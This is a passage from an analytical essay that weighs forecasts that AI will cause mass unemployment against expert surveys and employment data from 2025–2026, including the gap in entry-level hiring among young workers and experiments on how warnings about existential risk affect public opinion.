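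Goldman's research gives good reason to doubt that the losses will be spread evenly over time. Lichtenberg reports Briggs's finding that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and dropped sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Employers tend to put off automation layoffs until business is bad, when displaced workers have the most trouble finding other jobs. If half of the 9% lost their jobs during a two-year recession and each spent 11 months out of work, AI would add about 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, beyond the rise caused by the recession.

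## What economists and forecasters expect for work

Goldman Sachs and Amodei each speak for one company. In March 2026, researchers published job-loss forecasts from a much wider group that included economists, AI company employees and superforecasters. Few people in the group expect US unemployment to get near 10% by 2030, even if AI advances very quickly.

### The wording of Amodei's forecast

Amodei forecast 10–20% unemployment within one to five years in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on May 28, 2025. That means between May 2026 and May 2030. US unemployment was still under 5% in May 2026, so the fastest version of the forecast has already failed.

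Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei reaffirmed his forecast in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, although the framing has shifted considerably since the interview. Anyone scoring the forecast should keep the original deadline, because a forecaster could otherwise postpone it indefinitely by repeating "one to five years" annually.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. He and Amodei could both be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the future, although Fortune sees a sharp tension between them. Still, each year without a material rise in unemployment from AI leaves less time for Amodei's forecast to come true. A panel surveyed in mid-2026 by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, expected unemployment of about 4.4% from the end of the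 year through mid-2027. Even the most pessimistic quarter expected only about 4.7%.

If the panel is right, unemployment would then have to more than double in under three years to reach 10% by May 2030. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s raised it that fast, from 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants each spent about eight hours on the survey, and the team paid experts $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than a typical poll.

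Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey. The 69 economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and the team reweighted their answers to correct for differences in experience and region. Only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists the team had tried to recruit.

Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do so as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

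| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take an expert eight hours | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | 39% |
| Moderate | AI can do nearly all freelance jobs of up to five days | Load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people | 47% |
| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world | 14% |

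The other groups gave similar answers. AI experts put rapid progress at 16%, superforecasters at 13% and the public at 18%.

### What economists expect in each scenario

These are the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The last column gives their unconditional forecasts, which allow for all three scenarios.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
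| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2030 | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
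| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

Even with rapid AI progress, economists forecast levels of labor force participation and wealth concentration that have precedents. Participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists also expect rapid progress to raise the typical household's income. Their median forecast for 2050, after inflation, is $100,000 with rapid progress and about $93,000 without assuming a particular pace of progress, up from about $81,000 in 2023.

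Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 than slow progress. They multiply the 4.2-percentage-point gap in labor force participation between the two scenarios by about 270 million adults and round down. Some of the difference might come from people who stop working because AI has made them rich enough to, rather than from lost jobs.

The calculation also assumes that labor force participation would fall to 59.2% even without AI. But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes official projections for Congress, expects it to be about 62% in 2050. Against that baseline, rapid AI progress would remove about 19 million people from the labor force. Economists may be more pessimistic than the CBO about the effects of an aging population, or they may expect even slow AI progress to push some people out of work.

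Economists most often explained their mild forecasts by pointing out that businesses take a long time to reorganize around a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Even if AI progresses rapidly and can outperform every freelance programmer, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 10% when no particular pace of progress is assumed. Other economists mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts may also be mild because participants stayed too close to the charts of past data they saw while answering.

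Amodei's warning was mainly about people starting office careers, and economists expect little harm to them either. They forecast 11% unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 9.5% when they assume no particular pace of progress. They also expect white-collar work to remain about a fifth of the labor force in every scenario. The white-collar forecast is weak evidence against Amodei because the survey sorted jobs by industry. A hospital's billing clerk, for example, counts as a care and service worker, so many entry-level office jobs could disappear without changing the white-collar share.

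A government that planned only for the median forecasts would also overlook a serious risk. When the researchers combined the economists' full ranges of answers, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid. That would mean more than 40 million fewer people in the labor force than at today's rate. Since economists give rapid progress a 14% chance, this scenario alone implies about a 2% chance of such a drop.

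### Whether the forecasts add up

If economists' beliefs are consistent, their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by probability, should roughly equal their unconditional forecast. For participation in 2050 the sum is:

(0.386 × 59.2%) + (0.474 × 57.0%) + (0.140 × 55.0%) = 57.6%

The unconditional forecast is 58.3%, or 0.7 points higher. The same sum for 2030 gives 60.8%, compared with an unconditional forecast of 61.0%. These small gaps don't show that anyone reasoned badly, because the probabilities are averages and the forecasts are medians, and medians needn't add up across a group even when every member's answers do. The researchers also checked each participant's forecasts and asked people to correct inconsistent ones.

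The speed of AI progress makes little difference to these forecasts. By the same sum, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would lower their forecast by 2.6 points, from 57.6% to 55.0%. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 50% to 60%. Their disagreement about what very capable AI would do to work was far larger than the change in their typical forecast with the speed of progress.

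### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, writing in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, job-loss forecasts depend mainly on expectations about AI's capabilities, so people who agreed about how good AI will get would mostly agree about jobs.

Karger and colleagues illustrate how that could be true with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects economic growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, which averages 4.4%. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't, which averages about 2.8%. If B accepted A's 40%, B's average would rise to about 3.8%, closing two thirds of the gap, so the two disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

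To find out whether real economists resemble A and B, the researchers split up the variance, a standard measure of spread, of the economists' forecasts. Suppose someone repeatedly picks a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then an outcome from the range that economist considers possible. The total variance of these outcomes is the average variance within each scenario plus the variance between the scenarios' averages. The researchers then divided each part into economists' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other.

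| Source of variance | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI's effects and other economic events | 85.2% | 56.7% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about those outcomes | 11.6% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement between economists about whether progress will be rapid | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

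In economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about outcomes accounts for about 200 times as much variance as disagreement about rapid progress. The AI experts' forecasts show the same pattern. But most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

The method slightly exaggerates the contrast because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress appear to disagree about economics. The medians for those scenarios are only 2.2 points apart in 2050. Even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, that split would explain less than 3% of the total variance.

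A bigger problem is that the scenarios end in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then can imagine very different AI in 2050, and the method would count this as a disagreement about economics. One participant expected AI to have the same abilities by 2050 in all three scenarios. The 2030 results largely avoid this problem, and disagreement about outcomes is still more than 50 times as important in them.

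A second group of forecasters supports the finding. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its standing panel. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but forecast participation of 60.0% in 2050, higher than the main survey's 58.3%. If beliefs about AI determined beliefs about jobs, one would expect the panel's participation forecast to be lower. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups contained different people.

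Cunningham's view doesn't fit these economists. If Amodei persuaded them that AI will outperform nearly everyone by 2030, their median unemployment forecast would rise only from 5% to 6%. To move them further, he would need evidence other than better AI test scores that employers will adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, or that displaced workers won't find other jobs. But the finding may not apply to people with more extreme expectations. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample and scenarios may miss those in the AI industry who expect the fastest progress.

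### How far apart 6% and 10–20% are

The next table shows each group's unemployment forecasts if AI progresses rapidly. The typical participant saw a 10% chance that unemployment would exceed the high estimate.

| Group | Median, 2030 | High estimate, 2030 | Median, 2050 | High estimate, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 6.0% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| AI experts | 7.0% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
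| Superforecasters | 6.0% | 11.0% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Public | 5.4% | 8.7% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Even with rapid AI progress, the typical economist thinks unemployment could plausibly rise only to about the bottom of Amodei's range by 2030. AI experts are only slightly more worried, so Amodei's forecast is unusual even among people who work on AI. Economists expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to unemployment, close to the peak increase Goldman Sachs expects.

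The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. In the Clark Center's poll of prominent US economists, Erik Hurst of the University of Chicago said that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered labor force participation instead of raising unemployment. James Stock of Harvard thought AI would probably do the same.

The two forecasts are much closer if we count everyone without a job. The economists' median forecasts for 2030 under rapid progress are 59.3% participation and 6% unemployment, which would leave about 55.7% of adults with jobs (0.593 × 0.94). If participation stayed at its February 2026 level of 62% and unemployment rose to 10%, the mildest version of Amodei's forecast, the figure would be 55.8% (0.62 × 0.90). The match isn't exact, because about half a point of the fall in participation would happen even with slow progress. Still, the economists'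 forecast implies nearly as much lost work as Amodei's. But they give rapid progress only a 14% chance, and they expect people to leave the labor force instead of searching for jobs.

Unemployment of 20%, the top of Amodei's range, would leave fewer than half of adults in work at today's participation rate. None of the groups' median forecasts comes close to that by 2030.

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for jobs, which affects what a government should measure. If a government waited for unemployment to reach 10% before helping displaced workers, it might never act, even if several million people had given up looking.

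### The Chicago poll and the economists' letter

In May 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business polled economists on whether AI would cause a substantial increase in unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that, weighted by each economist's confidence, almost two thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed.

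Their uncertainty is consistent with the moderate median forecasts in the larger survey. The typical economist in that survey forecast 5% unemployment in 2030 but thought anything from 3% to 7.8% was plausible. Someone with that range in mind could reasonably answer "uncertain" when asked about a "substantial" increase, especially since the poll didn't define "substantial".

The Chicago panel was more worried about pay. Just over half agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and 13% disagreed. José Scheinkman of Columbia University reconciled the two answers by explaining that falling demand for some skills causes unemployment where employers can't easily cut wages, but lower or stagnant wages elsewhere. The United States has fairly flexible wages, so AI could do a lot of harm to American workers without causing the unemployment Amodei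 predicted.

Nearly 70% of the panel also agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially less certain. That uncertainty may matter more to a student choosing a degree than the unemployment rate does.

Two months later, many economists sounded much more alarmed. On July 13, 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab released a four-sentence open letter saying "we must act now". ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The signers warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster, possibly with "large-scale job displacement".

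The letter is weak evidence that economists now expect mass unemployment. It gives no probability or unemployment rate, and someone who gave rapid progress a 14% chance could sign it without contradiction. The signers also chose to take part, while the Clark Center polls a fixed panel. But the letter does show that many eminent economists consider the risk serious enough to prepare for, and a median forecast of 5% unemployment doesn't show that. In April, Semafor had already quoted a New York Times report that economists, though mostly skeptical so far, were "starting to take seriously the possibility" that AI could disrupt the job market.

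### Which scenario looks most like 2026

Karger and colleagues wrote their scenarios in 2025, and AI has already passed parts of the slow one. In that scenario, AI in 2030 rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but the leading systems of 2026 already match or exceed the moderate scenario in theoretical research. In software, they fall between the slow and moderate scenarios. Robots have not yet passed the slow scenario.

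Economists gave the slow-progress scenario a 39% chance, which now looks too high. Dropping it and keeping the other two in proportion gives moderate progress a 77% chance and rapid progress 23%. The weighted forecast for labor force participation in 2050 then falls from 57.6% to 56.5%, a difference of about three million people. Correcting the outdated view of AI's progress therefore isn't enough on its own to produce a forecast of mass unemployment.

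The scenarios' main weakness is that they assume AI will advance at office work and physical work together. Amodei's forecast is about office jobs, and AI could learn to do nearly all of them while robots still struggled to wash dishes. Experts judging such a world in 2030 might call it moderate progress because of the robots, even though office workers would face AI as capable as in the rapid scenario. The survey has no separate forecast for this case, which is one of the likelier ones on present trends.

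The forecasts for each scenario will be harder to check than Amodei's, because if progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will learn whether economists were right about the effects of rapid progress.

An earlier test is how much people use AI at work. Economists expect generative AI to assist with about 10% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. If the share passes 10% well before 2030, businesses will be adopting AI faster than economists assumed, and the economists' main reason for expecting mild effects will be much weaker.

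## What employment data show so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics for this figure and explains that the rate fell because 178,000 people left the labor force, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. AI has not caused mass unemployment, but economists disagree about whether it has made office careers harder for young people to start.

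### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to compare employment in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. In November 2025 they raised the figure to 16%.

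Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, puts the gap at 19%. This figure isn't comparable with the original 13% because the measure has changed. By the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months.

The 19% is a relative gap between two groups of occupations, not a 19% fall in jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19% gap. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the other occupations.

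Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Employment of young workers fell in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers gained employment in jobs that depend on experience. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

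Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the choice of method.

A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), found a similar pattern in government records. In the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the United States and Britain.

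The drop in hiring probably had another cause besides AI. The Census paper shows hiring falling immediately after November 2022, when hardly any employer had reorganized its work around a chatbot, though some managers may have held back on hiring in anticipation.

### Studies that find little effect

American researchers mostly infer the effect of AI from a worker's occupation or industry. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes among people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes among those that hadn't.

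Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers reported being more productive, but pay and hours didn't change. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2% after two years. The result also holds for early-career jobs and workplaces that invested heavily in AI. If AI were the main reason employers hire fewer beginners, hiring of beginners should have fallen most at the workplaces that use AI most.

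The Danish study is the best evidence against blaming AI for job losses, because its data show who used AI. But the data run only to about the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own. Denmark's labor market may also respond differently from America's.

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Gimbel and colleagues, found that the mix of occupations across the US workforce was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI spread. The occupations most exposed to AI weren't losing workers faster than others. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, a smaller share of people would work in the jobs it does best. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes the labor market as still stable.

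The Yale and Stanford results can both be right. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 7% of all workers and 40% of them are in exposed occupations, those exposed young workers are 2.8% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall among them would then equal about half a percent of all jobs. That would barely show in the national mix of occupations, though it would matter a great deal to people leaving college.

Studies of pay disagree too. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to measure exposure to AI in 321 occupations. They report that real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer jobs for young people and little change in base pay. Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, so they could have missed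 job losses among beginners.

Their largest effect, a 24.3% decline, was among service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. This is strange for a technology used mostly in offices. Low-paid workers received unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, so their wage growth would probably have slowed afterwards anyway. Davis (2026) found that wages in exposed sectors hadn't fallen, which is compatible with slower growth.

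### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main finding, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

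The 1.5 million figure is the difference between the actual number of jobs, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million there would be if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Most of that gap is jobs that were never created rather than jobs people lost. Its size therefore depends on how many white-collar jobs we assume the economy would have created, and other reasonable assumptions give quite different totals.

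| Assumption about white-collar jobs | Expected jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| They stayed at their April 2023 level | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| They followed the 2005–2019 path, but grew 0.3 points a year more slowly after 2019 | 32.7 million | 0.8 million |
| They followed the 2005–2019 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| They grew as fast as other jobs after April 2023 (about 3.5%) | 33.7 million | 1.8 million |

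The whole shortfall would disappear if the underlying growth rate had slowed by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019. An aging population and lower immigration could account for some of that slowdown. Measuring from April 2023 has the opposite problem, because companies had just finished a hiring boom and some decline was likely.

Still, a shortfall appears under every assumption in the table. *Frozen job ladder*, from the Canadian bank RBC, finds that finance, insurance and information services have moved furthest from both their pre-pandemic and pre-2022 trends. So white-collar hiring has weakened, though by how much is uncertain.

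RBC thinks it is too early to blame AI, partly because productivity was growing at an annual rate of only 0.8%, compared with more than 3% when computers and the internet spread. But the 1.5 million missing employees equal only about 1% of American jobs. If AI had done all their work, output per worker would be only about 1% higher in total, with the gain spread over several years. Slow productivity growth is therefore weak evidence against an effect of this size, though it is good evidence against a large effect on the whole economy.

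The report also found that, in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share was almost unchanged. This comparison is more useful than the 1.5 million figure for judging AI's role because it doesn't require guessing how fast employment should have grown.

RAISE US helps workers train for an economy with more AI and has the backing of two dozen companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. It therefore has some interest in the problem being serious. However, the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

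### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the fastest pace in decades and technology companies were starting to cut staff. A fall in hiring after that date could therefore have several causes. To tell them apart, researchers need to look at jobs that one cause would affect and another wouldn't.

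| Explanation | Comparison that would separate it from AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Exposed industries with others that are equally sensitive to interest rates | Rates may explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses |
| Overhiring after the pandemic | Young people's employment in exposed jobs now with its level before the pandemic | It has fallen below that level, relative to other jobs |
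| Tax rules on research | Exposed jobs with and without research work, before and after the rules changed | The gap remains without technology firms and computer jobs |
| Offshoring | The same occupations in the United States and abroad | Indirect: the gap remains without jobs that people can do remotely |
| Remote work | Exposed jobs done in offices with exposed jobs done from home | Researchers disagree |
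| More graduates | Graduates in exposed jobs with graduates in other jobs | The gap shrinks when researchers account for education |

The estimate for interest rates comes from *You're (not) Hired*, which also found that exposed industries aren't unusually sensitive to monetary policy. Interest rates alone can't easily explain why the gap in ADP's records kept widening long after rates had peaked.

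Overhiring is harder to rule out. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already lost the relative gains they made during the pandemic, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, so the later decline is more than a return to normal. But a company with too many staff of all ages will usually stop recruiting before it dismisses anyone. Any hiring freeze hurts beginners most, so it would produce a fall concentrated among the young. The fall's concentration in occupations where people use AI to automate work is better evidence that AI contributed.

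The tax explanation is that programmers became more expensive to employ in 2022, when American companies had to start spreading their deductions for software development and other research over at least five years instead of taking them at once. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. The employment gap grew from 15% to 19% over the following year, although it should have started to close if the rule had been the main cause. Companies can be slow to change their hiring plans, but the tax rule also can't explain weak hiring of customer service staff, who do no research.

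The effects of offshoring and AI on employment may overlap. If companies were only moving work abroad, employment in those occupations should rise in the countries that receive it, whereas AI should reduce hiring in both places. But AI can also make foreign workers more competitive. Transformer cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who has heard that companies in markets such as the Philippines use AI to lower their prices and put more pressure on American rivals. When AI and offshoring together cause a job loss in this way, no comparison will cleanly separate their effects.

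According to the consulting firm McKinsey, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find an employment gap after controlling for remote work. Both groups could be partly right, since the first studies unemployed graduates and the second studies employment in particular occupations.

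Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (2025) adds tariffs, immigration policy and the number of college graduates to the list of possible causes of the weak job market. Hill's *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (2026) describes research linking college majors to later employment and pay. Hill thinks the research strengthens the case that AI is involved but doesn't rule out the correction in technology hiring as a cause.

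AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations. Nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the decline, and the Danish results are a good reason to doubt that it did before 2025.

### Why unemployment can stay low

People who never get hired don't file for unemployment benefits or appear in layoff announcements. They may stay in school, take a job that doesn't need a degree, or stop looking for work. Even if all the young people missing from exposed occupations kept looking and found nothing, the rough figures above imply that the unemployment rate would rise by only about half a percentage point.

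Other parts of the labor market have also done well. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that about 73% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, managerial, financial or administrative jobs, compared with 29% of non-graduates that age, so weak office hiring mainly affects graduates. Guastella's *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (2026) cites another Burning Glass analysis, which found that the unemployment gap between workers with and without degrees has shrunk. A national average can hide a worse job market for one group if conditions are better for another.

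A shrinking labor force also keeps the unemployment rate down. Rainey reports that the labor force lost a million people in a year. If they had all stayed and looked for work without finding any, unemployment would be about 4.6% instead of 4.0%. Many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with almost no net immigration, average growth of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Growth that slow would have been a warning sign a few years ago.

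### Why a recession could reveal more

Suppose a company has 100 office workers, ten of whom leave every year, and AI lets 90 people do the same work. The company can shrink to 90 within a year, without laying anyone off, by not replacing the workers who leave. The only people affected are the ten it would otherwise have hired.

In a recession the same company might need only 75 people. It would have to dismiss some, and fewer would leave voluntarily because other employers wouldn't be hiring either. When sales recovered, it would need only 90 people, not 100, because 90 had been enough even before the recession. Unemployment would therefore rise quickly during the recession and then fall more slowly than usual. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found this pattern in earlier automation, with routine jobs disappearing mostly in downturns.

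The United States hasn't had a recession since ChatGPT's release, so low unemployment so far is weak evidence of how AI would affect workers in one. Because companies lay people off in every recession, researchers trying to identify AI's effect would have to compare jobs exposed to AI with others that usually suffer equally in downturns, then see which ones employers refilled afterwards.

### What the data count against

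Employment data clearly contradict forecasts that AI would have caused mass unemployment by now. Managers have also overestimated its effects. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that in a McKinsey survey about a year ago, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In this year's survey, only 14% said it had, and two thirds saw little or no change in total employment. The respondents may not be the same people, but a gap that large suggests that executives' predictions about their own staffing should be given less weight.

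Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points by May 2030 to reach the bottom of Amodei's forecast range, but it has recently been falling. The other part of his forecast, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, is less far-fetched. If the gap for young workers in exposed occupations kept widening by four points every eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That is less than half, but it would still be a serious loss, and it could happen with unemployment well below 10%. The trend may not continue, and part of it may have nothing to do with AI.

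The data also give little support to confident claims that AI is harmless to workers. The Danish and Yale studies can't show how more capable agents will affect workers once employers have organized work around those agents.

The unemployment rate may never show clearly whether Goldman's forecast was right, because an increase of less than one point, spread over several years, would be hard to distinguish from the effects of interest rates or immigration. The economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress can't be checked yet, because AI hasn't reached the level they assume. In the meantime, monthly figures on hiring by age and occupation will be more informative than the national unemployment rate and should show trouble earlier.

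## How the warnings affect the public and governments

Forecasts of AI catastrophe and job loss influence people long before anyone can check them. Critics say the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, serve the companies that issue them, and frighten governments into making bad rules. Researchers have tested in experiments how warnings change public opinion, but the evidence about companies' motives and government decisions comes mostly from the events of 2026.

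### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

*Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

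Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first study rated what AI could do. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. Those in the third rated capabilities, likelihood and importance.

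The headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many comparisons the researchers made.

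| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
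| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The one fall, of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Based on its unadjusted P value, the third study is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

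People in all groups also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This fits with Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before they heard much about extinction.

The experiments can't show how legislators spend their time. A reader can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, but a committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between the two subjects. Participants also read a few headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from months of news coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

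To test how warnings affect legislatures, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and spending on each subject before and after a surge in warnings. The results would still be hard to interpret, because an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face can cause both the warnings and the hearings.

### How people respond to forecasts of job loss

Warnings about jobs seem to get more public attention than warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on existential risk haven't mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when messages mention nearer harms, such as disruption to work or damage to relationships and mental health.

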